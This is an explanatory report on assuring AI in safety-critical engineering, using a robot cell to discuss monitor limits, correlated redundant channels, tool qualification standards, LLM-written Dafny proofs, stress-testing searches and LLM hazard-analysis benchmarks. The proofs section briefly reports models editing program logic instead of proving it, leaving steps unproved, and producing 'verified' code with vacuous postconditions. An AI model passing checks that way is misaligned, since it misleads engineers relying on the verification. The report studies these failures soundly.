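Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, but argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be all three. A verifiable monitor is small enough for a proof or exhaustive testing, a tolerant one steps in only when necessary, and a sensitive one prevents accidents across a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, a laser sensor picks up reflections from snowflakes. A monitor that brakes when 10% of the readings show something close may miss a motorcycle that blocks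 fewer of them, and may also brake for heavy snow. Raising the threshold to 90% would make it miss larger obstacles. Adding software to filter out the snow makes the monitor harder to verify.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies however clever the guard is. Suppose its sensor gives identical readings for a worker and a metal part. The arm must stop for the worker and should keep going for the part. A guard that wrongly lets the arm continue for at most 1% of workers must then stop it for at least 99% of parts. More generally:

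α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability of allowing a dangerous action and β the probability of refusing a safe one. The third quantity, δ, measures how far the sensor's readings differ between the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With δ at 0.5 and α at 1%, the guard must stop for at least 49% of parts. No improvement in the software could lower that figure, so the engineers would need a better sensor.

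One approach is to have the complex system prove that its action is safe. In "certified control", proposed by Jackson and colleagues, the main controller selects laser readings showing that the road ahead is clear. The monitor checks only that the readings are authentic, far enough away and close enough together to leave no gap for an obstacle above a certain size. If the controller can't supply such readings, the car is not allowed to proceed.

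The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. In a test with confetti as snow, the controller left out the confetti readings and the monitor accepted the rest. The team then made the controller wrongly discard readings from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left a gap in the evidence, and the monitor did not let the car continue. The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162, including libraries. The team proved the monitor's code correct by hand. The proof does not cover very thin objects, and the monitor would treat a paper bag like a falling rock.

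The cell could use the same principle by requiring laser readings from the far side of the zone before the arm may run fast. A reading from the far wall shows that nothing blocked the beam. Photographs are harder to use as evidence because a patch of grey pixels could be floor or overalls.

If a perception failure can be detected only by another perception system, the guard will probably be a learned component too. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a guard that receives the same inputs as the model and predicts the risk in the model's output. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard may need AI for perception, and call such a system "unassuredly guarded". Engineers then need the same kind of evidence for the guard that they lacked for the detector.

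Learned monitors can also be weak. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested three on real robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Before conditions changed, the monitors gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one 56%, 62% and 68% of the time, averaged over four models. Guessing would give 50%. The lowest-scoring monitor keeps learning, and it had an advantage only after conditions changed. These monitors predicted failed tasks, which are not necessarily dangerous, but a guard with such scores would deserve little credit in a safety case.

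### Two channels that miss the same people

A guard that nobody can fully assure may still help if it fails on different occasions from the component it guards. Suppose the camera and a second channel each miss 1 in 1,000 entries, and the arm slows if either detects a person. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same entry once in a million entries.

Shared misses quickly destroy this advantage. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximation for two channels with the same small miss rate p:

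probability that both miss ≈ ρp + p²

The correlation ρ is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. When p is small, ρ is roughly the share of one channel's misses that the other repeats. If that share is a tenth, the pair misses about 1 entry in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if the misses were independent.

| Correlation between misses | Both channels miss | Missed entries a year in one cell |
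|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 2 |
| 0.58 | 1 in 1,700 | 12 |

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that diverse conventional programs can be significantly more reliable together than alone, but the gain is usually much smaller than it would be if they failed independently. Experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others repeatedly found that failures were correlated. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that some situations are hard, so every version may get them wrong.

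Neural networks seem to behave similarly. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks in a pair learned from the same images, their errors correlated at 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced the correlation to 0.57 to 0.66, while using a different network design made hardly any difference. The letter networks trained on separate images each misread about 10% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have misread the same letter about 1% of the time, but the measured correlation implies about 6%.

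These networks made far more errors than a usable person detector would, so the table's last row is only an illustration. Rare misses could be more or less correlated than common ones. But given these results, anyone who wants to multiply two miss rates together should first have to show that the misses are independent.

*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) suggests forcing designers to make different choices, which might even produce failures that coincide less often than they would by chance. Gottschalk and colleagues tried training networks to make different errors and could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks got worse.

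Low correlation is also hard to prove. The engineers would need roughly three million entries, or 150 years in one cell, to show that it is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. Testing the pair directly for a miss rate of 1 in a million would take about as long.

Combining different kinds of sensor is more promising. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the correlation further by giving networks different views of three-dimensional digits, but not enough to justify assuming independence. They did not test real cameras against lasers. In the cell, clothing and posture can affect the camera without affecting the scanner, which is a physical reason to expect fewer shared misses. Oil mist could still obscure both, and both rely on the same brake. If the brake fails once in 100,000 demands, better detection can't reduce the system's failure rate below that.

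The rule for combining the channels matters as well. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object as readings from different sensors took priority, and it never determined her path. In the cell, any channel that detects something should be able to slow the arm by itself.

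### False stops

Letting either channel slow the arm also means the system produces false alarms from both. Requiring both to agree makes false alarms rarer, but the pair then misses nearly 2 entries in 1,000, about twice as many as one channel alone.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes measuring how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains compared with a perfect model, and how much the monitor reduces availability. A monitor that stopped the arm permanently would score very well on the first two measures but make the arm unavailable.

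Even a low false alarm rate can make a cell unusable. At 50 frames a second, a false alarm in 0.1% of frames means one every 20 seconds on average. The engineers could require five suspicious frames in a row before an alarm, but this takes a tenth of a second, which is half the detector's time allowance, and a worker walks 16 centimetres in that time.

Winther and Fredriksen treat unnecessary stops as a matter of reliability, which fits a machine that is safe at rest but fits a car on a motorway less well. SMIRK's developers therefore treated needless braking as potentially fatal. Stopping may not be enough to make a robot safe either. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which it can put down only if there is a suitable surface within reach. Workers who lose ten minutes to every false stop may also have a reason to tape over the scanner.

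Nuclear plants reduce the problem by layering their systems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a limitation system usually sits between the ordinary controls and the emergency shutdown, and keeps the plant running within a safe range. This makes disruptive shutdowns rarer. The limitation system doesn't have to guarantee safety, because the shutdown system does that. The cell's camera has the same role, and a second learned channel could share that role without any claim that the two fail independently.

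### Whether the component still needs assurance

Some researchers reply that the component still matters when it has a guard, because how well the guard works depends on which errors the component makes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a conventional monitor with a laser sensor triggered emergency braking. They kept the monitor the same and trained the network further.

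| Traffic | Network | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Earlier version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | After more training | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Earlier version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | After more training | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The additional training made the network safer but the whole car more dangerous. The network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who assumed the monitor's success rate had stayed the same would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

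The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can occur, not that it is common. They still conclude that engineers must assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network, which makes a guard much less attractive.

This result is compatible with the guarantee proved by Wan and colleagues. That guarantee requires a guard that, except with a small stated probability, permits no dangerous action in any situation the network could create, but the simulated monitor prevented only 54% to 76% of crashes, varying with the network and the traffic. So the answer depends on whether the safety case takes any credit for the component.

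Suppose the cell's camera misses 1 entry in 1,000 and the scanner fails to catch 1% of those, so 1 entry in 100,000 is dangerous. Retraining halves the camera's misses overall, but the camera now misses twice as many of the workers who lean in over the conveyor, above the laser beam. The scanner then fails to catch 4% of the camera's misses, which doubles the dangerous entries to 1 in 50,000. A safety case that multiplies the two rates needs evidence about the camera and must be redone whenever the camera changes. If the scanner meets the SIL 2 limit for every way of entering the zone, with no credit for the camera, retraining the camera cannot undermine the case.

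The engineers should therefore prefer the second kind of guard wherever the layout allows it. Where it doesn't, as for many cars on public roads, they need both a guard and assurance of the component. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this too, and describe a spectrum from trusting the AI fully to not trusting it at all.

Even a perfectly assured guard protects only against the hazardous events it was designed for. Emergency braking can prevent a collision ahead, but it doesn't keep a car from getting in the way of emergency services. San Francisco has reported dozens of such incidents involving driverless taxis. The scanner keeps the moving arm away from people, but the gripper could throw a part during any emergency stop, and the cell has no guard against that unless somebody listed the hazard.

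## AI as an engineering tool: how its errors spread and are caught

In the robot cell, a language model writes the first list of hazards. No safeguard like the laser scanner can compensate for a hazard the model leaves out, so the engineers have to find the model's errors before they sign the analysis.

Engineers relied on fallible tools long before language models. A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, can turn a correct program into a faulty one, and a test tool can report a pass when the program failed. Safety standards therefore require engineers to work out what harm a tool's errors could do and, for riskier tools, to gather evidence that the tool works. This process is called tool qualification, and it finds errors. *Tool qualification considerations for tools supporting STPA* (Krauss, Rejzek and Hilbes, 2015) cites a 1999 NASA survey in which, among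 participants who had qualified their tools, 44% found errors in development tools and 57% found errors in verification tools.

### How the standards grade tools

EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides from the certification company UL Solutions, gives the standard's three classes:

- T1: the tool's output cannot contribute, directly or indirectly, to the safety system's executable code. Examples are text editors and requirements tools that generate no code.
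- T2: the tool supports testing or verification. Its errors can hide a defect but cannot create one. A static analysis tool belongs here.
- T3: the tool's output can contribute to the executable code, as a compiler's does.

T1 tools need no qualification. For T2 and T3, engineers need a document specifying the tool's behaviour and an assessment of the risks. T3 tools also need validation, which usually means testing them against that specification.

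Under ISO 26262, the car safety standard, engineers first assess a tool's impact. If they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor hide one, the tool gets confidence level TCL1 and needs no further qualification. Otherwise, the level is TCL1 if they have high confidence of catching the error, TCL2 if they have medium confidence and TCL3 if they have less. Siemens points out that a tool cannot "achieve" a TCL, although some suppliers advertise one. The same compiler could be at TCL1 in a project that tests the compiled program thoroughly and at TCL3 in one that doesn't.

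Aviation has a separate standard for tools, DO-330, with qualification levels from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on the tool's role and on how critical the software is, from level A down to level D. A tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software needs TQL-1 at level A and TQL-4 at level D. For level B software, a tool that could at worst overlook an error needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks. A user can qualify a tool without data from its developer only at TQL-5.

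### Classifying the hazard-drafting model

Only IEC 61508 bears on a factory cell, but the other two standards make a useful comparison.

To classify the hazard-drafting model under IEC 61508, the engineers ask whether its output can contribute to executable code. It can, loosely, because hazards lead to requirements and requirements lead to code. But the standard's examples put requirements tools that don't generate code in class T1, so the model is T1 too. EL-Sayed objects that errors in a safety analysis tool can affect safety, yet T1 requires no risk analysis and no measures against them.

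Under ISO 26262, an omitted hazard is an error the tool could introduce, so the engineers must judge how likely they are to notice it. Under DO-330, they ask whether anyone checks the output and whether the draft replaces other work, such as a hazard workshop.

Krauss and colleagues worked through these questions for software that supports STPA, a hazard analysis method that starts from control actions. The analysis below applies their reasoning to the cell's model.

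| Standard | Engineers check the whole draft | Engineers rely on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | T1 | T1, though Krauss and colleagues recommend T2 |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 | TCL3, unless some later step would probably reveal the omission |
| DO-330, for level B software | No qualification | TQL-4 |

The engineers intend to check the language model's draft, but the exemption in the middle column for output that people check by hand assumes a check that nobody can carry out in full. Krauss and colleagues had in mind a program that stores an analysis its users typed in. Users can confirm that such a program has not lost any entries by comparing its output with what they entered. The language model generates the entries itself, so checking its draft for completeness would mean confirming that the cell has no other hazards, and the engineers have no second list to compare it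 with.

Krauss and colleagues also note that most of these standards require qualification only for tools used to develop software, so a company could argue that a hazard analysis tool is outside their scope. The researchers want qualification for every engineering tool that supports a safety-related system.

A third edition of IEC 61508 may change the result. The draft scheme in EL-Sayed's slides exempts a tool only if its errors have negligible impact compared with human errors, which would be hard to argue for a model that writes the first draft. For other tools, the scheme sets a qualification level based on the tool's impact, the safety function's importance and the user's means of detecting errors. If the importance grade follows the SIL, a tool that generates content for a SIL 2 function, with no dependable way to detect its errors, would need the second of four levels, at which a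 record of previous use is highly recommended.

### Why testing the tool settles little

Some engineering tools fit this system well. According to Rockwell Automation's *Application Development and Testing*, the company's software for programming safety controllers is certified to IEC 61508's clause on tools, and users need not justify it further during coding and testing. The software does a narrow task with a known correct result, and engineers install the same version that an assessor examined.

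A language model that lists hazards is harder to validate than a compiler. Engineers can test a compiler on a program whose behaviour the language's rules fully determine and check that the compiled version behaves that way, but no rule determines the correct hazard list for a robot cell. They can test the model on old cells with hazard lists they trust, but a model that scores well on those may still do poorly on a cell with a new kind of gripper. The old lists may also have gaps, and if they were published, the model may have been trained on them.

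The output also varies from one run to the next. Suppose the model includes thrown parts in 90% of its drafts for cells like this one. A single test will probably find nothing wrong, but a company that uses one draft for each of ten new cells has a 65% chance of at least one draft that omits the hazard. To claim with 95% confidence that the model omits it in fewer than 1 in 100 drafts, the engineers would need 299 drafts in a row that include it, and that result would cover only one hazard and one wording of the request. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) warns that small changes in wording can change the output substantially. Some models can be set to give the same answer every time, but any omission in that answer then recurs every time too.

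Under IEC 61508, engineers must qualify each new version of a support tool. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that this is slow and expensive, while new models appear quickly. A supplier may also change a hosted model without telling its users. Engineers can avoid such changes by running a fixed copy on their own computers or by getting a contractual promise of a frozen version. They would still have trouble building up the record of use that the standard's draft third edition favours, because the supplier may withdraw a version before it has one.

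Testing is useful for rejecting models that leave out obvious hazards. But passing such trials doesn't replace checking each draft, and *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* lists the qualification and certification of these tools among the open questions. The hazard tool described there restricts the model to small steps. It first produces a system description and requirements for engineers to review, and only then suggests hazards. An engineer who sees that the description omits the gripper can correct it before the omission reaches the hazard list.

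### Autonomy, impact and observability

When a model is hard to qualify, engineers can instead classify each use of it. Otten and colleagues grade uses by autonomy and by impact, which is low, medium or high. Autonomy runs from "assisted", where the model only improves what a person wrote, through "guided" and "supervised" to "fully automated", where nobody checks the output. The two grades together place each use in one of four risk classes, from minimal to high.

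One of their examples is a model that looks for unclear or incomplete requirements and proposes new wording. They rate it as low risk because an engineer approves every change and so notices deviations immediately. The engineer can catch a bad proposal this way, but not a defective requirement that the model failed to flag, because there is no change to approve. Their other example is a model that decides whether a law applies to a situation, for users with little legal knowledge. They count it as fully automated and high risk because these users can't tell whether the answer is right. A lawyer using the same model could notice a mistake because the lawyer can judge the output, even though the model is just as autonomous.

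In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models by impact, autonomy and the observability of the model's output. They call this scheme the IAO taxonomy, and compare the safeguards for each kind of use with those that engineers already apply to conventional automation. They expect language models to benefit engineering substantially, but to be a significant source of risk without safeguards.

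Unwarranted rejection of these tools can reduce safety, as can over-reliance on them. If a model suggests that a gripper might throw a part and the engineers dismiss the idea because it came from a chatbot, a real hazard to workers may go unaddressed. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) applies STPA to engineers' own use of a model and recommends training those engineers as well as validating the output.

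The cell's draft hazard analysis is similar to a draft of the controller's code in autonomy and impact, because in both cases the model produces a document, a person approves it, and an error could injure someone. Errors in the code are much easier to observe, however, because an engineer can run it and watch the arm.

### Which outputs can engineers check?

An output is checkable if someone can tell whether it is right without relying on whatever produced it, ideally with much less effort than it took to produce. The best example is a mathematical proof in a suitable format. A model may need thousands of attempts to find the proof, but a small program can check the finished proof step by step. A failing test is nearly as good, because an engineer can run it again. The model's version and how it arrived at the proof or test do not matter, so the problems with qualification largely disappear.

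The claim that a hazard list is complete has no such check. A single missing hazard would refute it, but someone has to think of that hazard first, and failing to think of one is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

Completeness can be checked when someone has fixed the list of things to cover. Suppose the team asks the model to apply eight HAZOP guidewords to each of 15 signals in the cell. A short script can confirm that the draft covers all 120 pairs, and another can confirm that every listed hazard has a requirement. Neither script would detect that the draft had missed a hazard that involves no signal, such as a part flying out of the gripper.

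| AI output | Available check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a program | Run a proof checker | Whether the property is the right one |
| Failing test or simulated accident | Run it again, then try it on real equipment | Whether there are other failures |
| Controller code | Review it, test it, or prove it against the specification | Errors in the specification |
| Summary of a test report | Compare it with the report | Errors in the report |
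| One entry in a hazard list | Trace the event through the design | How often it would happen |
| "There are no other hazards" | Compare with an independent analysis | Hazards missing from both |
| Estimated failure rate | Recalculate with another method and simulator | Assumptions that both share |

A reviewer can easily check the references in a safety argument drafted by a model, but it is harder to check the claim that nothing undermines the argument.

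An independent analysis is the closest thing to a check on completeness, and it can give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing. Suppose the model lists 40 hazards, a team that has not seen the draft lists 30, and 24 are on both lists. The model found 24 of the team's 30, or 80%. If it found 80% of all hazards, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. This calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a hazard more likely to be on the other. In practice, the obvious hazards will be on both lists and the obscure ones on neither, so more than four are probably missing. The estimate is also invalid if the team reads the draft before starting its own list.

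### Proofs written by language models

Suppose a language model writes the function that sets the arm's speed limit, in millimetres per second. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it could look like this:

```
method SpeedLimit(person: bool) returns (limit: int)
  ensures person ==> limit <= 250
{
  if person { limit := 250; } else { limit := 2000; }
}
```

The line that begins with "ensures" is a postcondition, a property that must hold whenever the function finishes. Here it requires a limit of at most 250 whenever "person" is true. The verifier turns the program and the postcondition into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which either proves that the property holds for every input or fails to. If someone changes "limit := 250" to "limit := 300", the verifier rejects the program.

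Verifiers need more help with longer programs. Somebody has to supply an invariant for each loop, a statement that stays true on every pass, and finding good ones takes expertise. Models can now do much of this work. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes using them to develop specifications, code, invariants and proofs, with the verifier's error messages as feedback. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) follows the same principle: a model proposes plausible candidates and the verifier filters out the wrong ones, so a model that fails 19 times out of 20 is slow but not dangerous.

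In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 26.8% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean's score was low mainly because the models' training in Lean was on mathematics rather than programs. The best single-model result on Dafny proofs had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89%, and newer models probably do better.

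Engineers must make sure that the model proves the original program, since editing a program can be easier than proving it correct. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) includes a check that compares the program before and after the model's edits and blocks any change to its logic. With this check, a store of proof strategies and a filter for unnecessary invariants, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored 86% on a standard set of Dafny problems, 16 percentage points more than it did alone. Proof languages also have commands that let a user leave a step unproved, so engineers need to search for those too.

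None of this shows that the model proved the right property. Suppose the postcondition above were "limit <= 2000". The verifier would accept the function as written, but also one that ignores the person and always returns 2000.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show how common this can be. They reproduced another team's method, in which a model writes Dafny programs that a tool then translates into Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at simple programming exercises. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. The verifier had established other properties, such as that the programs finish, but hardly ever that they gave the right answers. The postconditions were missing because the example program in the models' instructions had none, and the models followed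 it.

The 1.9% is a strict measure, because a program can state a meaningful property without referring to a separate specification, but only about one accepted program in twenty stated any postcondition. On its own, "99.1% verified" would badly mislead readers about what the proofs covered.

In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every proof must refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs for basic exercises and 14.8% of those for competition problems failed hidden tests. Some specifications were presumably too weak, although the tests or the translation could also be at fault. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list. If its specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. The method is also far from routine use, since only 535 of 6,870 attempts at the competition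 problems succeeded from start to finish.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 real problems reported by users of large Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 produced repairs that passed all the hidden tests for 425 of them. Language-model auditors then searched for inputs on which each repair behaved differently from the official one, and found some for 134 of the 425 (32%). A few of these differences may be harmless, but each is a case the tests did not cover.

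Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success on the hidden tests from 85% to 95%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. The difficulty was in writing the specification, not in producing code and proofs that satisfied it. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by three language models, and the most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was omitting part of the required behaviour. For example, a specification might describe one function exactly but ignore two others that the repair also had to change. As with hazard lists, what the model wrote was mostly right but often incomplete, although Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors' verdicts can be wrong.

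Some mechanical tests can expose a weak specification. Ma and colleagues require that verification fail for the original, faulty code and for most versions of the correct code with one small deliberate error. The cell's engineers could delete the line that lowers the speed limit and run the verifier again, and if the proof still succeeds, the property is too weak.

They would still have to notice what nobody specified. If the camera's cable comes loose, "person" may stay false for hours, and the function will return 2000 every time. The proof is correct, but a hazard analysis that included loose cables would have led someone to require a different property.

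### Learned search for failures

AI can also search for situations in which the detector or the arm's controller fails. If the cell injures a simulated worker once in a million entries, random simulation may need a million runs to produce one accident. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, can concentrate the search on situations that seem likely to lead to a failure.

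In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses the disturbances at each moment of a simulated run, such as how the worker moves or how much noise the camera picks up. It earns a reward if the arm hits the worker, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. Suppose one accident requires five independent disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 10, and another requires two that each have a probability of 1 in 100. The first sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second 1 in 10,000, so the program learns to produce the second because it earns a larger reward. The engineers get the most plausible accident the program could find, which is usually more useful than a very unlikely one.

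Researchers developed dense reinforcement learning for testing self-driving cars, where useful training data is scarce. For most of a simulated drive, nothing that other road users do could cause a crash, so a learning program gets almost no information from it. The method removes those stretches from the training data and keeps the moments when a choice matters, such as whether a neighbouring car cuts in. The simulated traffic then behaves normally most of the time and dangerously at those moments.

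Engineers can check an accident found this way. For example, if the search reports that the detector misses a worker kneeling behind a sheet of metal, an engineer can replay the run, then put a dummy and a metal sheet in the real cell with the press switched off. If the detector misses the dummy, the team has found a real fault, even if the search program or simulator is poor. If the detector finds the dummy, the simulator may have drawn the metal badly, and the check has taken an afternoon of the team's time.

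Estimating a failure rate is another matter, because the search deliberately makes accidents more common than they are in ordinary use. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each run, a technique known as importance sampling:

weight = probability of the situation in ordinary use ÷ probability of the situation in the search

Suppose workers kneel in the dark corner behind the conveyor on 1 in 100,000 entries, and the search puts them there in half of its runs. Each of these runs gets a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs end in a miss, all of them in that corner, the estimated miss rate is

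1,000 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000 = 2 in a million entries

With random simulation, the engineers would have needed about half a million runs to see a single miss. The method avoids those runs, but its result depends on an estimate of how often workers kneel there, 1 in 100,000. If they kneel there ten times as often as estimated, the miss rate is ten times as high.

A worse problem arises when the search generates a situation far less often than it occurs in practice. Suppose workers carry sheet metal on 1 in 1,000 entries and the detector misses half of them, but the search has learned to concentrate on the dark corner and generates sheet metal only once in a million runs. The true miss rate is then about 1 in 2,000. In 10,000 runs there is a 99% chance that sheet metal never appears, in which case the engineers will report 2 in a million, about 250 times too low. If it appears once and the detector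 misses the worker, that run has a weight of 1,000 and the estimate jumps to 1 in 10. The method is correct on average over very many repetitions, but a team that runs it once can't rely on that average.

The simulator also limits how accurate the estimate can be. Even with perfect weighting, the estimate is only the detector's miss rate in simulation. If every simulated worker wears the same overalls, no search will reveal that the detector has trouble with workers dressed differently. Engineers can check the estimate against random simulation for failures common enough to appear in both, then repeat the search from a different starting point or in another simulator. If the results agree, a large error is less likely, but they could all share the same error.

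A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the detector may be good or the search may be poor. The engineers can test the search by planting a fault. For example, they can retrain a copy of the detector without any pictures of kneeling people and run the search on that copy. If the search misses the planted fault, then its finding no failures in the real detector is very weak evidence that the detector is good.

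## How well AI performs hazard analysis

Nobody can fully verify that a hazard list is complete, so the robot cell's engineers need to know how good a language model's draft is likely to be. The draft has to list hazards that could really occur, such as the arm striking a worker who reaches past the press, and cover all the hazards that matter, including a part flying out of the gripper. If the engineers also ask for ratings, the model's estimates of how severe and how likely each kind of harm is have to be accurate. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, and most studies measure only one or two.

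### Proposing hazards

The first experiments used models that are now several generations old. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked a model for the unsafe control actions and accident scenarios of a simple water heater, and two analysts experienced in STPA judged the answers. About 64% contained something useful, according to Siddique's summary in *The Competence Shadow* (2026). Siddique also cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much of HARA as they could and still considered expert review crucial.

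*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini on HAZOP without human help. Each model received a standard request and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's pipes, vessels, valves and sensors. The researchers compared the models' worksheets, which were dozens of pages long, with one written by experts.

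All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would be valid.

Text similarity is a poor measure of hazard analysis because a wrong scenario can use nearly the same words as a right one. In a gas separator, "the outlet valve closes and the pressure rises" describes a real danger, but changing "closes" to "opens" makes it nonsense. A company that tested a drafting tool by comparing its text with old worksheets could therefore get a very misleading result.

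The safeguards the models suggested were also heavily biased towards procedures. For the robot cell, a similar draft would list plenty of training and warning signs but few screens or stronger grippers. Because procedures should come last, the engineers would have to rework the draft even where its hazards were right. The study covers one diagram and older models, and newer models may well do better.

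Two case studies from the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium kept people involved. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) divided the analysis of a portable water production system into several requests, supplied worked examples and had system experts review the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements from models with those of experienced engineers, and concluded that the models could improve documentation, traceability and the transfer of knowledge, but not replace expertise. Both studies offer practical experience but are too narrow to establish a general error rate.

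### Covering the hazards that matter

Researchers measure coverage against a reference list, usually one written by experts. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a Fraunhofer study, is the closest to the robot cell because it concerns collaborative manufacturing. Its tool retrieves safety texts relevant to the system and adds them to the request to the model. To improve the search, the model first writes an imaginary document of the kind needed, and the tool looks for real texts that resemble it.

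The Fraunhofer researchers compared this tool with an ordinary language model and with experts working alone. The tool's hazards were higher in quality and better structured than the ordinary model's, and it took less expert effort than traditional workshops. But its list of hazards was less complete than the experts'. The published abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear what share of the hazards the tool missed. The use case was also limited, and the comparison could not show whether the tool missed hazards that the experts also overlooked.

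Querying a model repeatedly does not necessarily make its analysis complete. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) uses STPA as a test of completeness. The method extracts a system's components from a document and systematically combines them with possible unsafe actions. Recall, the share of the reference items that a model finds, levelled off at about 92% for every model. Precision, the share of a model's proposals that are correct, kept falling with more extraction queries. Further queries to validate the results removed some of the false items.

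At 92% recall, a model would miss about 8 of every 100 known unsafe actions. This task is probably easier than the cell's, because the document already names the components. Finding a hazard that no document mentions could be much harder.

An omission at the start of a hazard analysis can cause it to miss a whole group of hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. If an AI model overlooks the signal from the cell's brake sensor, it will not list any of the ways that signal can fail. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested how well models read parts and signals from diagrams of several automotive systems. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, measured against an expert-validated reference.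 Results were markedly worse when the diagrams were poorly drawn.

### Rating risk in 3,000 automotive cases

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide much more detailed evidence on ratings in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 cases from real automotive projects in which certified safety engineers did HARA under ISO 26262. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not, but the cases differ in manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speeds and other road users.

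The rating consists of exposure (E0 to E4), severity (S0 to S3) and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 means the harm is hardest to avoid). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a simple rule for combining them. A sum of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any part, requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

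Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Each model saw three similar solved cases as examples. It described the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk, then rated severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the ASIL. The researchers ran the test twice, once with the examples alone and once with an added instruction to write out the causal reasoning before answering.

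Another language model scored the descriptions against the experts' versions on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated well with those of certified engineers. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and instruction, the score for identifying the people at risk was at least 0.86. The score for the chain of events leading to the accident never exceeded 0.20. Wu and colleagues describe the models as often good at plausible hazard narratives, which fits the scores for people at risk much better than those for the chain of events.

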